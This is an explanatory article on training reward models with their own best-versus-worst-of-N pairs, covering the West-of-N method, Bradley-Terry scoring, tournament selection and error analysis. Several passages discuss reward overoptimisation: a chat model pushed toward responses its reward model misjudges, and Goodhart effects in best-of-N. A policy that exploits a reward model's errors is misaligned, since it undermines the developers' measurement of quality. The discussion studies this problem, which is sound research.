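# Reward model self-training on best-versus-worst-of-N pairs

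## What does a reward model learn from, and why train it on its own choices?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat assistants. The language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

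A reward model is usually trained on pairs of responses that people have compared. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so several research groups have tried to have a model make the comparisons instead. In self-training on best-versus-worst-of-N pairs, the current reward model ranks N sampled responses to a prompt and is then retrained on the top and bottom responses as if a person had compared them. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) named the method by contracting "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". The method looks circular, since the model being improved also produces the rankings it learns from. Whether it is circular depends on what a reward model learns from a comparison.

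### From comparisons to scores

Meta described a typical way of collecting comparisons in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses sampled from different variants of the model, and picked the better one. They also rated how much better it was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/ unsure". Each record holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$. Meta built the reward model from a copy of the chat model, replacing the component that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number.

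People supply choices, and the model has to supply scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_+$ to $y_-$ is

$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_+)}}{e^{r(x,y_+)} + e^{r(x,y_-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

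If one response scores 2.0 and another scores 1.0, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%, of people would choose the higher-scoring response. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of zero gives an even split. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the gap. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

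Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded human choices most probable. In practice this means minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

over all the comparisons. In the example, if the annotator chose the response with the score of 2.0, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose the other one, the loss is 1.31. The strength of the correction follows the same pattern: the slope of the loss with respect to the gap equals one minus the probability that the model had given to the annotator's choice. That comes to 0.27 when the annotator agrees with the model and 0.73 when the annotator disagrees. Where the model already ranks a pair correctly with a gap of 4, the correction shrinks to 0.018. A reward model learns a good deal from being contradicted and rather little from being confirmed, which is an awkward fact for any method that feeds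 it its own opinions.

A reward model of this kind is a pointwise scorer, because it scores each response alone. A pairwise scorer reads two responses together and outputs which is better. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds for the social chat models that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They used the pointwise scores for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each response, and used both models to help choose between candidate policies. A third option is a judge, a language model that compares or grades responses in words, usually with written reasoning. Here, "scorer" means any of the three.

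The standard measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of human comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response that people chose. Random guessing would score 50%. Meta's helpfulness reward model for *Llama 2* reached 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons. Its accuracy was 80.7% on pairs where the annotator had marked one response as significantly better, but only 54.7% on near-ties. Annotators also agree with one another less often about similar responses, which explains some of the lower accuracy on near-ties.

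### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi$ is adjusted to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\big).$$

The expression rewards high average scores and penalizes differences from a reference policy $\pi_0$, typically the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the scores are only estimates, and a policy optimized for them without a constraint can end up producing bad responses that score well.

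Best-of-N selection is simpler. A developer samples N responses from the policy, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. The developer can show that response to the user or, as Meta did with successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model, fine-tune the policy on the winners. Meta found that as the number of samples grew to 100, the median score stayed level while the maximum kept rising, so a larger N yields a higher-scoring winner. Whether people also consider that winner better depends on the reward model.

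Direct preference optimisation (DPO) (Rafailov et al., 2023) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference copy of the policy.

### Why human comparisons go stale

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses from the current policy, but the human comparisons it learned from mostly cover responses from other sources. A response is on-policy if it comes from the policy that the reward model will help to train, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, such as another company's model or last month's version of the same one. On summaries of Reddit posts, Pace and colleagues found that their policy's own samples were orders of magnitude more likely under the policy than the responses in the human-labelled dataset.

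*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the resulting problem as a reward-model generalisation gap, the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the responses it was trained on and on the optimised policy's responses. Even if the gap starts small, it tends to grow during training because the changing policy produces lengths, formats and styles that were rare in the comparison data, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

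The clearest measurements come from Nie and colleagues, who collected human comparisons in batches and retrained their pointwise reward model after each batch on all the data so far. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on four batches from late 2024.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
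| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model scored 72.5% on its own batch and 57.2% on a batch collected less than four weeks later. After each new batch was labelled and added to the training data, accuracy on that batch recovered, and accuracy on older batches fell little. In a second set of comparisons, which annotators made while chatting live with the characters, the September model fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51% on later batches, which is roughly chance. These drops do not measure the policy's drift alone, because users' conversations also changed between batches. A team deciding whether to use last month's reward model in this month's training run still needs the combined figure.

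The same team found that a chat model can be optimised too far against a reward model. One of its reward models scored version 12 of the chat model higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts, whereas successful versions had usually won on 50% to 65%. A second reward model, for internal rather than user traffic, put the win rate at only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement depth (how much active users used the product) was 2.9% lower. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chat model towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

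Off-policy data also weakens DPO. In *CroCo* (2026), the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on preference pairs made from its own responses. When the pairs came from another model, aya-3B, and everything else stayed the same, it gained at most 1.7 points, and its scores often stayed flat or fell slightly. This result is about policies, so it supports using on-policy data for reward models only by analogy. Off-policy data is also not worthless to a reward model. Meta kept open-source comparisons of other models' outputs in its Llama 2 training mix and saw no harm from them.

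The straightforward remedy is to keep collecting human comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the early RLHF experiments on language models, labellers kept comparing fresh samples throughout reinforcement learning, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. Meta did the same on a large scale. Its annotators delivered comparisons in weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning Meta gathered preferences on responses from the latest chat model, because reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in total, about 380,000 more than the largest open-source preference dataset it listed beside its own. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives theoretical support for this approach. It derives an error bound with a term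 for the mismatch, which can shrink when preferences are collected closer to the policy's own distribution, but the analysis gives no rule for how many labels are needed.

Few developers can pay for a million comparisons that start to go out of date as soon as they arrive. They can use a stronger language model as the judge instead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *The Flip Side of RLHF* that this makes the developer dependent on an outside model and limits the reward model to that judge's ability. On-policy responses cost almost nothing by comparison, since the policy can generate as many as anyone wants, so only the labels are scarce.

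### Self-training and its puzzle

Self-training is one of the oldest machine learning methods for problems where examples are plentiful but labels are scarce. A teacher model, trained on the few labelled examples, labels the unlabelled ones. A student model then trains on both sets and may become the teacher for another round. The teacher's labels are called pseudo-labels. When a model labels which of two responses is better, the result is a pseudo-preference pair.

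*Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analysed a machine that had to detect an unknown, fixed pattern in noise. If a teacher told it when the pattern had occurred, the machine converged on the best possible detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output. The self-taught version never reached the optimum, but in any practical case it performed almost as well.

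Thirty years later Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the idea to words with two meanings. One example was "plant", which occurred 7,538 times in a body of text and meant either vegetation or a factory. Yarowsky labelled only the sentences that contained "life" or "manufacturing", 82 of one sense and 106 of the other, and left 98% of the data unlabelled. A classifier trained on those few sentences picked up further clues, such as "animal" and "equipment". It then labelled the sentences about which it was confident, retrained on the enlarged set, and repeated the process. By the end, broader clues such as "plant growth" and "assembly plant" had replaced "life" and "manufacturing" at the top of its list. Over twelve words the method averaged 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled text.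 The comparison slightly favours self-training, which also used a rule that a word tends to keep one sense throughout a document. Without that rule its best average was 95.5%, still high for a method with almost no labels.

Self-training has been applied to reward models as well as to word senses. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, used a pairwise scorer to pick the better response in each unlabeled pair, kept the pairs on which it was at least 80% confident, and retrained the scorer with them. This is circular because each label is the scorer's own choice. Some other methods avoid the circularity by constructing the label, for instance by prompting a model to write one good response and one bad one on purpose, so that the label follows from how the pair was made and doesn't depend on a scorer.

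Suppose the teacher gives a 73% chance that one response in a pair is better, and the student starts out as a copy of the teacher. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, if the pseudo-label records that 73%, the student's prediction already matches it and the correction is zero. If the label is rounded up to 100%, the correction is 0.27 in the direction the student already leans, so the student becomes more confident about the pair but orders it as before. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, states the general version that if the teacher pseudo-labels all the unlabelled data at once, the student will perform identically to the teacher.

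Any improvement has to show up on other examples. Training on one pair changes parameters that also determine the scores of thousands of other responses, so the model's rankings of some of those responses may change. Yarowsky's classifier had already labeled a sentence about "plant life" as referring to vegetation. From that sentence it learned to use the word "animal" as a clue, which let it classify other sentences that did not contain "life". The choice of training examples matters for the same reason. Amini and colleagues describe the usual rule of keeping only confident pseudo-labels, which assumes that a classifier makes most of its mistakes near its decision boundary.

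The student can also differ from the teacher in useful ways. *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* (Junxian He, 2019) traced much of self-training's benefit in machine translation to dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training. This noise forces the student to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which corrects some of the teacher's errors. The finding suggests the survey's word "identical" is too strong for neural networks trained with noise.

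None of these routes guarantees that self-training changes only the model's wrong judgments. Yarowsky found the process mostly self-correcting, because language offers many overlapping clues to the same meaning, but warned that certain strong clues could become "entrenched" as signs of the wrong sense. He widened the context window and randomly shifted the confidence threshold to correct such errors. A reward model that wrongly favors long answers would have a similar problem, because each new batch of its own labels would reinforce the bias.

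## How does West-of-N turn sampled responses into new comparisons?

West-of-N constructs pairs that its scorer ranks with high confidence, whereas He, Wang and colleagues searched for such pairs among existing unlabelled ones. Pace and colleagues, at Google Research and ETH Zürich, published West-of-N in January 2024. Their October 2024 revision kept the algorithm and added a third dataset and a second family of models.

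### The algorithm

The method starts from some labelled comparisons, some prompts without labels, and a policy that can respond to them.

1. Train a base scorer, the teacher, on the labelled comparisons. Its output $P_\theta(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)$ estimates the probability that people prefer response $y_i$ to response $y_j$.
2. Take an unlabelled prompt $x$ and sample N responses from the policy.
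3. Keep the pair that the teacher separates most, and discard the other N − 2 responses:

$$(y_+, y_-) = \underset{y_i,\, y_j}{\arg\max}\; P_\theta(y_i \succ y_j \mid x).$$

4. If wanted, drop the pair when it fails a quality filter.
5. Once every prompt has gone through steps 2 to 4, train a new reward model, the student, on the old comparisons and the new pairs together.

With N = 2 there is only one pair to choose, so the procedure reduces to plain self-training. Pace and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) fits the same description, with a language model prompted to compare two responses as the teacher. RLAIF skips step 1 because this model needs no labelled comparisons.

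The teacher's ranking determines the label in step 3, however far apart the two responses are. If the teacher ranks them the wrong way round, no later step corrects the error. Reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD), which Pace and colleagues ran as a baseline, instead labels each pair according to the prompts that produced it. For the summarisation task, they prompted Google's PaLM 2 for, say, a "coherent" summary and then an "incoherent" one, and labelled the first as better without scoring either.

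### A teacher that compares and a student that scores

Step 3 is easy with a pointwise teacher, which scores all N responses separately. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair with the widest gap and therefore the highest predicted preference probability. Pace and colleagues still chose a pairwise teacher because pairwise scorers tend to be more accurate.

Pace and colleagues took their evidence from *SLiC-HF*, in which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a pairwise and a pointwise model on the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries, starting from the same 11-billion-parameter language model. The pairwise model matched the human choice in 73.23% of the validation comparisons and the pointwise model in 71.34%. Zhao and colleagues had expected the pairwise model to do better because the human raters had also compared summaries side by side. Pace and colleagues add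 that a pairwise model's judgments do not all have to fit a single scale.

The pairwise model reads a post and two summaries, marked A and B, and outputs the text "A" or "B". The pointwise model reads the post and one summary and outputs "good" or "bad", and its probability of "good" serves as the score. Pace and colleagues adopted both formats, so their student differs a little from the textbook reward model: it trains on each comparison as two separate examples, with one response labeled "good" and the other "bad". These labels probably suit extreme pairs better than near-ties, where one of two almost equally good summaries is still labeled "bad".

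The student has to be pointwise because reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, and a pairwise scorer only gives the probability that one response beats another. A developer can convert such probabilities into scores. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, fixed the score of a baseline response $y_b$ at zero and derived every other score from a comparison with it:

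$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{P(y \succ y_b \mid x)}{1 - P(y \succ y_b \mid x)}.$$

A response with a 73% chance of beating the baseline scores about 1.0. The conversion loses some detail because it compares each response only with the baseline, so two good responses are never compared with each other. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained travel-planning agents on rankings of eight attempts at each task. The agents reached an average win rate of 27.8% when the rankings came from comparisons with a single reference attempt, and 32.9% when they came from all 28 possible comparisons between attempts.

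*ArenaRL* also weakens the claim that reinforcement learning needs a pointwise scorer. Zhang and colleagues turned each attempt's rank into a reward, from 1 for first place down to 0 for last, and trained the policy on that. But the judge has to make a batch of comparisons for every prompt throughout training. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which also trains a policy on tournament results, cut the number of judge calls per prompt from 28 to 21, but training still took 68 hours. In West-of-N, the slow comparisons happen only once, while the developer builds the dataset, and the pointwise student then scores each response in a single call.

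### Eight summaries in a tournament

A pairwise teacher doesn't score each response individually, so it has to find the best and worst responses by comparing pairs. Pace and colleagues do this with an elimination tournament adapted from Zhao and colleagues.

Suppose a student writes on Reddit that she borrowed her flatmate's guitar without asking and cracked its neck. He comes home in two days, and she can't decide whether to confess or have it repaired in secret. The policy produces eight summaries of her post. The last column shows how the teacher would rank them if it compared every pair.

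| | Summary | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cracked flatmate's guitar after borrowing it without asking. He's back in two days. Confess or secretly repair it? | 1 |
| B | Broke a guitar. Should I tell him? | 4 |
| C | My flatmate is furious that I broke his guitar. | 7 |
| D | Cracked my flatmate's guitar. Should I confess before he gets back? | 2 |
| E | Need advice on repairing a guitar. | 5 |
| F | Borrowed guitar and cracked it and flatmate is back soon and what do I do? | 3 |
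| G | My flatmate broke my guitar. | 8 |
| H | Flatmate, guitar, two days, help. | 6 |

The first round pairs the summaries at random: A with D, B with G, C with E, and F with H. The teacher picks A, B, E and F. It then compares the winners with one another. A beats F, B beats E, and A beats B, so A is the best of the eight. Among the first-round losers, the summary that loses each comparison stays in. C loses to D, G loses to H, and then G loses to C, which makes G the worst. The new training pair is A over G.

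This took ten comparisons instead of 28. D, the second-best summary, ended up among the losers because it was compared with A first. This doesn't affect the result, since the method keeps only the best and worst responses. As long as the teacher's preferences are consistent, the best response wins every comparison and the worst loses every one, however the responses are paired. A and G were never compared with each other, so a developer who wants the teacher's confidence in the final pair has to run one more comparison.

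With N = 64, the number that Pace and colleagues used, the first round takes 32 comparisons. Finding the best of the 32 winners takes 31 more, because each comparison eliminates one response, and finding the worst of the 32 losers takes another 31. The total is

$$\frac{N}{2} + 2\left(\frac{N}{2} - 1\right) = \frac{3N}{2} - 2 = 94.$$

Comparing every pair of 64 responses would take 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 comparisons. When the responses have a consistent ranking, no procedure is guaranteed to find the best and worst in fewer than 94 comparisons. The comparisons within a round are independent, so a developer can run them in parallel and finish in six rounds.

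West-of-N gets only one training pair from 94 comparisons and discards 62 of the 64 responses. In the tournament of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, every comparison between a winner and a loser supplied a training pair for the policy.

A pairwise scorer can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case the winner depends on which responses are compared first. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three chat models at a time. Its preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were about equally good. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was between 21% and 23% in every case. Both were prompted judges, not scorers trained on human comparisons, so the rates may not carry over. GPT-4-Turbo's higher rate for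 similar models is still a concern, because 64 responses from one policy are likely to include many of similar quality.

A single wrong verdict can also knock out the best response in the first round. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues found that random draws in elimination tournaments often made good attempts meet early, so they first ranked the eight attempts roughly against a reference and used that ranking to keep the strongest apart. The resulting agents had an average win rate of 32.5%, close to the 32.9% from comparing every pair. A double-elimination tournament with a random draw and the same number of comparisons gave 30.2%. A bad draw probably does less harm in West-of-N, which uses only the best and worst responses, than in *ArenaRL*, which trains on the whole ranking. If D had beaten A by mistake in the example, the pair would have been D over G, which is still a sound comparison.

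Zhang and colleagues also ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the attempts, because language-model judges tend to favour one position. Doing the same in West-of-N would increase the number of calls per pair from 94 to 188.

### Sampling, filtering and retraining

The 64 responses must differ to give a useful comparison, and the sampling temperature controls how much they vary. At temperature 1, the policy picks each word with the probability it computes for that word. At 0.7, a word that was four times as likely as another becomes about seven times as likely, so the responses stay closer to the policy's most probable words. At zero, all 64 would be identical.

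Pace and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7, both for West-of-N and later in reinforcement learning, so the student trains on responses drawn in the same way as those it will score. Liu and colleagues had also drawn 64 responses per prompt at 0.7, to make preference pairs for training a policy directly.

Every thousand prompts require 64,000 responses and 94,000 comparisons. This was feasible in these experiments partly because the responses were short, at most 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Long reports or multi-step agent tasks would take far more compute per pair.

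Pace and colleagues tested two optional filters:

- The confidence filter keeps only the pairs for which $P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x)$ is above a chosen quantile.
- The likelihood filter drops the pairs that the policy itself was least likely to write, measured by $\log \pi(y_+ \mid x) + \log \pi(y_- \mid x)$.

Pace and colleagues chose both cut-offs by checking which values worked best on validation data. As written, the likelihood filter will tend to remove long responses, because a response's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens and is usually lower for longer responses. They do not discuss this side effect. They also suggested, but did not try, training several teachers and dropping the pairs on which the teachers' predictions were too uncertain. This would guard against responses that one teacher happens to overrate.

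The student then trains on a 1:1 mix of original comparisons and new pairs. The original pairs keep human judgments in every training run, and the new ones add the on-policy responses that the human data lacks. To test the method, Pace and colleagues split each dataset in half. They trained the teacher on the labels in one half and had the policy write new responses to the prompts in the other. They could then check whether the new pairs were as useful as the second half's withheld human labels.

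Training one reward model took about a day, with 20,000 steps of eight examples each. The student takes one response as input while the teacher takes two, so the case in which a student that copies its teacher learns nothing from the teacher's own probabilities does not directly apply. The student has to score responses on a single scale that reproduces both the human choices and the teacher's widest separations.

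### Repeating the procedure

Once the policy has trained against the student, the West-of-N pairs become less representative of its responses, just as human comparisons do. Pace and colleagues therefore tried the cycle Meta used for Llama 2, but without new human labels.

In the first round, the teacher trained on human comparisons labels responses from the original policy, and a student learns from the resulting pairs. Reinforcement learning against that student produces a new policy. In the second round, the student becomes the teacher and labels responses from the new policy. A second student then trains on the human comparisons and the new pairs, again in equal parts. If the new teacher is a pointwise model, it doesn't need a tournament, because it can score all 64 responses and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

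The human comparisons are the same in every round, so they become more off-policy as the policy changes. Everything the second student learns about the new policy's responses comes from the first student's scores or from generalising the old human labels. An error in the first student can therefore pass into the second, though the human half of the mix may counteract it. Pace and colleagues stopped after two rounds. The second round improved the responses the reward model picked but lowered its accuracy on human comparisons.

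### What the method requires

The teacher must rank the policy's own responses better than chance, since a teacher that was usually wrong would fill the new dataset with reversed labels. It should be much better than chance, because the accuracy guarantee that Pace and colleagues prove weakens as the teacher's errors grow. Its training labels don't have to come from people, and in some experiments it learned only from RLAIF or RLCD pairs, which made the whole pipeline synthetic.

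The other requirements are unlabelled prompts and enough computing power to sample and rank dozens of responses to each. The prompts should resemble those that the policy will face in reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the new pairs will be on-policy, but for prompts unlike the ones used in that training.

West-of-N needs no new human labels or reference answers. It also avoids relying on a stronger outside model, a dependence that Wang, Wu and colleagues objected to, but the teacher's own ability limits it instead. A developer who can only send prompts and read responses can carry out every step of building the pairs except the likelihood filter, which needs the policy's probabilities.

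## Why would the extremes be labelled correctly more often than a random pair?

A teacher model is far more likely to mislabel a close pair than a clear one. Suppose its preference probabilities can be off by 15 percentage points. If it gives a 60% chance that one summary is better than another, the true figure might be 45%, and the label would be wrong. If it gives a 98% chance, the true figure is at least 83%, so the label is still right. West-of-N relies on this difference, because a moderate error cannot reverse the order of a pair when the teacher is very confident about it.

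### The theorem and its proof

Pace and colleagues state this argument as their Theorem 4.1. Let $P^*(a \succ b)$ be the true probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ for a given prompt, and let $P_\theta(a \succ b)$ be the teacher's estimate. The theorem assumes that the two never differ by more than some number ε, whatever the prompt and the pair:

$$|P_\theta(a \succ b) - P^*(a \succ b)| \le \epsilon.$$

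Then, as N grows, the selected pair $(y_+, y_-)$ satisfies

$$P^*(y_+ \succ y_-) \ge 1 - 2\epsilon.$$

A label is correct here if a person would agree with it. If ε is 0.05, at least 90% of people would agree with the label.

1. $P^*(y_+ \succ y_-) \ge P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_-) - \epsilon$, because the teacher overestimates the selected pair by at most ε.
2. $P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_-) - \epsilon \ge P_\theta(a \succ b) - \epsilon$ for any other pair, because the method selected the pair with the highest estimate.
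3. $P_\theta(a \succ b) - \epsilon \ge P^*(a \succ b) - 2\epsilon$, because the teacher underestimates the other pair by at most ε.
4. The first three lines hold for every choice of $a$ and $b$, including the pair on which people agree most. Pace and colleagues set that agreement to 1, which gives $1 - 2\epsilon$.

For example, let ε be 0.1 and suppose everyone prefers $a$ to $b$. The teacher must then give that pair at least 0.9. If it selects a different pair, it must have given that one at least 0.9 too, so at least 80% of people agree with the label.

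A developer can read the teacher's estimate for the selected pair. If it is 0.99, the first line alone guarantees that the true figure is at least $0.99 - \epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, that is at least 89% agreement instead of 80%, for any N and without the assumption in line 4. This is also a reason for the optional confidence filter.

### What the proof assumes

Line 4 requires a pair on which everybody agrees. If no pair gets more than 90% agreement, the guarantee falls to $0.9 - 2\epsilon$. Near-total agreement is easy to find across all possible texts, since almost anyone would prefer a decent summary to a string of random characters. But the policy has to write both responses, which is why the theorem requires N to grow without limit. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so an endless sample would eventually include the random characters, but a sample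 of 64 at a temperature of 0.7 almost certainly won't.

For a real pool, the first three lines still hold if $a$ and $b$ are restricted to the sampled responses. The guarantee is then the highest human agreement on any pair in the pool, minus 2ε. Among the eight summaries of the guitar post, nearly everyone would prefer A to G, so the guarantee is close to 1 − 2ε. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, the policy may produce 64 correct answers that differ only in wording. The clearest pair might then get 60% agreement, and the guarantee would exceed 50% only if ε were below 0.05.

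Even if everyone agrees on some pair, the bound exceeds 50% only if ε is below 0.25. Pace and colleagues did not measure ε, and it can't be worked out from the teacher's accuracy. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the teacher matched the human choice 72.5% of the time. If people were unanimous about every pair, each miss would be an error of at least 0.5, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. If people were often divided, even a teacher with no error could score 72.5%, because nobody can reliably predict one annotator's choice on a divided question. The actual level of agreement is presumably somewhere between these two cases.

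The most demanding assumption is that ε limits the error on every pair. A limit on the average error would not be enough, because the method searches for responses with unusual scores, and a response can get an unusual score either because its quality is unusual or because the scorer misjudges it. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Whether or Where?* that the best of 64 responses lies in the top 1% of the score distribution with probability $1 - 0.99^{64}$, or 47%. By the same arithmetic, the worst of 64 lies in the bottom 1% equally often. Ordinary test comparisons contain few such responses, so a scorer's measured accuracy depends little on how it scores them. Training data also contains few responses from the top of the distribution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Chasing the Tail* that a base model rarely produces high-reward responses, which makes examples of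 them hard to collect.

A reward model can be accurate on average over the policy's responses and still lead best-of-N to choose badly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs such a model. With it, best-of-N always picks the worst of a certain group of responses unless the sample includes one particular response.

Reward models also make large, confident errors on real data. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe a pair in which a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one. On a Bradley–Terry scale, that gap would mean 99.8% confidence that the wrong answer was better. A filter that kept only confident pairs would probably have kept this one.

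Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study theoretically how the choice of N affects what a reward model learns. They assume that an oracle ranks the responses, so every label is correct and their analysis doesn't address labelling errors.

### An example with normal errors

The theorem covers the worst case. A simple average-case model gives a better idea of why the method can work.

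Suppose each response has a true quality $q$ and the scorer makes an error $e$, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score is $s = q + e$, so error accounts for half of the variance in scores. The label is correct if the response with the higher score also has the higher quality.

A random pair is labelled wrongly only if the difference in error is in the opposite direction to the difference in quality and is also larger. Each condition has a probability of one half, and the two are independent, so the label is wrong 25% of the time and correct 75% of the time.

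The calculation for the extremes of 64 takes a few more steps.

1. Quality and error contribute equally to the score, so a response with score $s$ has an expected quality of $s/2$. Its actual quality varies around that value with a variance of 1/2.
2. If two responses have scores that differ by $g$, their difference in quality averages $g/2$, with a variance of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The label is therefore correct with probability $\Phi(g/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.
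3. The largest of 64 standard normal draws averages about 2.34 and the smallest about −2.34. Scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the average gap is $2 \times 2.34 \times 1.41$, or about 6.6.
4. At that gap, the label is correct with probability $\Phi(3.3)$, which is 99.95%.
5. The gap varies from one pool to the next: $g/2$ has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Narrow gaps lower the accuracy more than wide gaps raise it. Treating the gap as roughly normal, the average is $\Phi\big(3.31/\sqrt{1 + 0.45^2}\big) = \Phi(3.02)$, or about 99.9%.

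The scorer mislabels one random pair in four but only about one extreme pair in a thousand. Much of the improvement comes at small N. The same method gives an accuracy of about 89% for the extremes of four responses, 96% for eight and 99% for sixteen.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for this scorer. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so the scorer orders some possible pairs wrongly with near certainty. That puts ε close to 1 and the guarantee below zero. The labels are still almost always right, because such pairs are rare and the selected responses usually differ in quality as well as in error. But on average, half of the gap in their scores is error, which affects what the student learns from the pair even when the label is correct.

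### When large errors are more common

The example assumes that the scorer's error is unrelated to quality, has the same spread for every response and is rarely very large. Heavy-tailed error breaks the last assumption. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, so very large values occasionally occur.

With heavy-tailed error, a very high score usually means a very large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for error that is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the minimum score for keeping a response rises, the average quality of the kept responses eventually returns to the average of all responses. If the same happened at the bottom of the ranking, the best-scored and worst-scored responses would both be of ordinary quality, and the label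 would be no more accurate than chance.

A rough example shows how this could happen with 64 responses. Suppose a scorer judges 98% of responses perfectly, but gives 1% a huge undeserved bonus and another 1% an equally undeserved huge penalty. The sizes of these errors vary so widely that they outweigh any difference in quality. A random pair contains no such error 96% of the time, and when it does, the label is right about half the time, so 98% of random pairs are labelled correctly overall.

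For a pool of 64, there are three cases:

- In 27% of pools, the scorer makes no large error, and the label is correct.
- In 50%, it makes large errors in only one direction. The label is still correct about 98% of the time, because an overrated response of ordinary quality is usually better than the worst of the pool, and an underrated one is usually worse than the best.
- In 22%, it makes large errors in both directions. Both ends of the pair are then misjudged responses, and the label is a coin toss.

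Together these give 88%. With 512 responses, almost every pool contains errors in both directions, and accuracy falls to 51%.

| Scorer's errors | Random pair | Extremes of 64 | Extremes of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, as large as the variation in quality | 75% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Rare but huge, in 2% of responses | 98% | 88% | 51% |

The scorer that is better on ordinary pairs is much worse on the extremes, so a developer who chose a teacher by its accuracy on a standard test set would choose the wrong one. Pairing the best response with the worst offers some protection because misjudging one response rarely reverses the label, but this protection fails when the scorer misjudges both.

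Errors can cause trouble without being heavy-tailed if the scorer is less consistent about some kinds of response than others. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the scorer rates very good and very bad responses exactly, but its scores for middling responses have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses because their scores are the most spread out.

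Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when this happens for questions with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers normal with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

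$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

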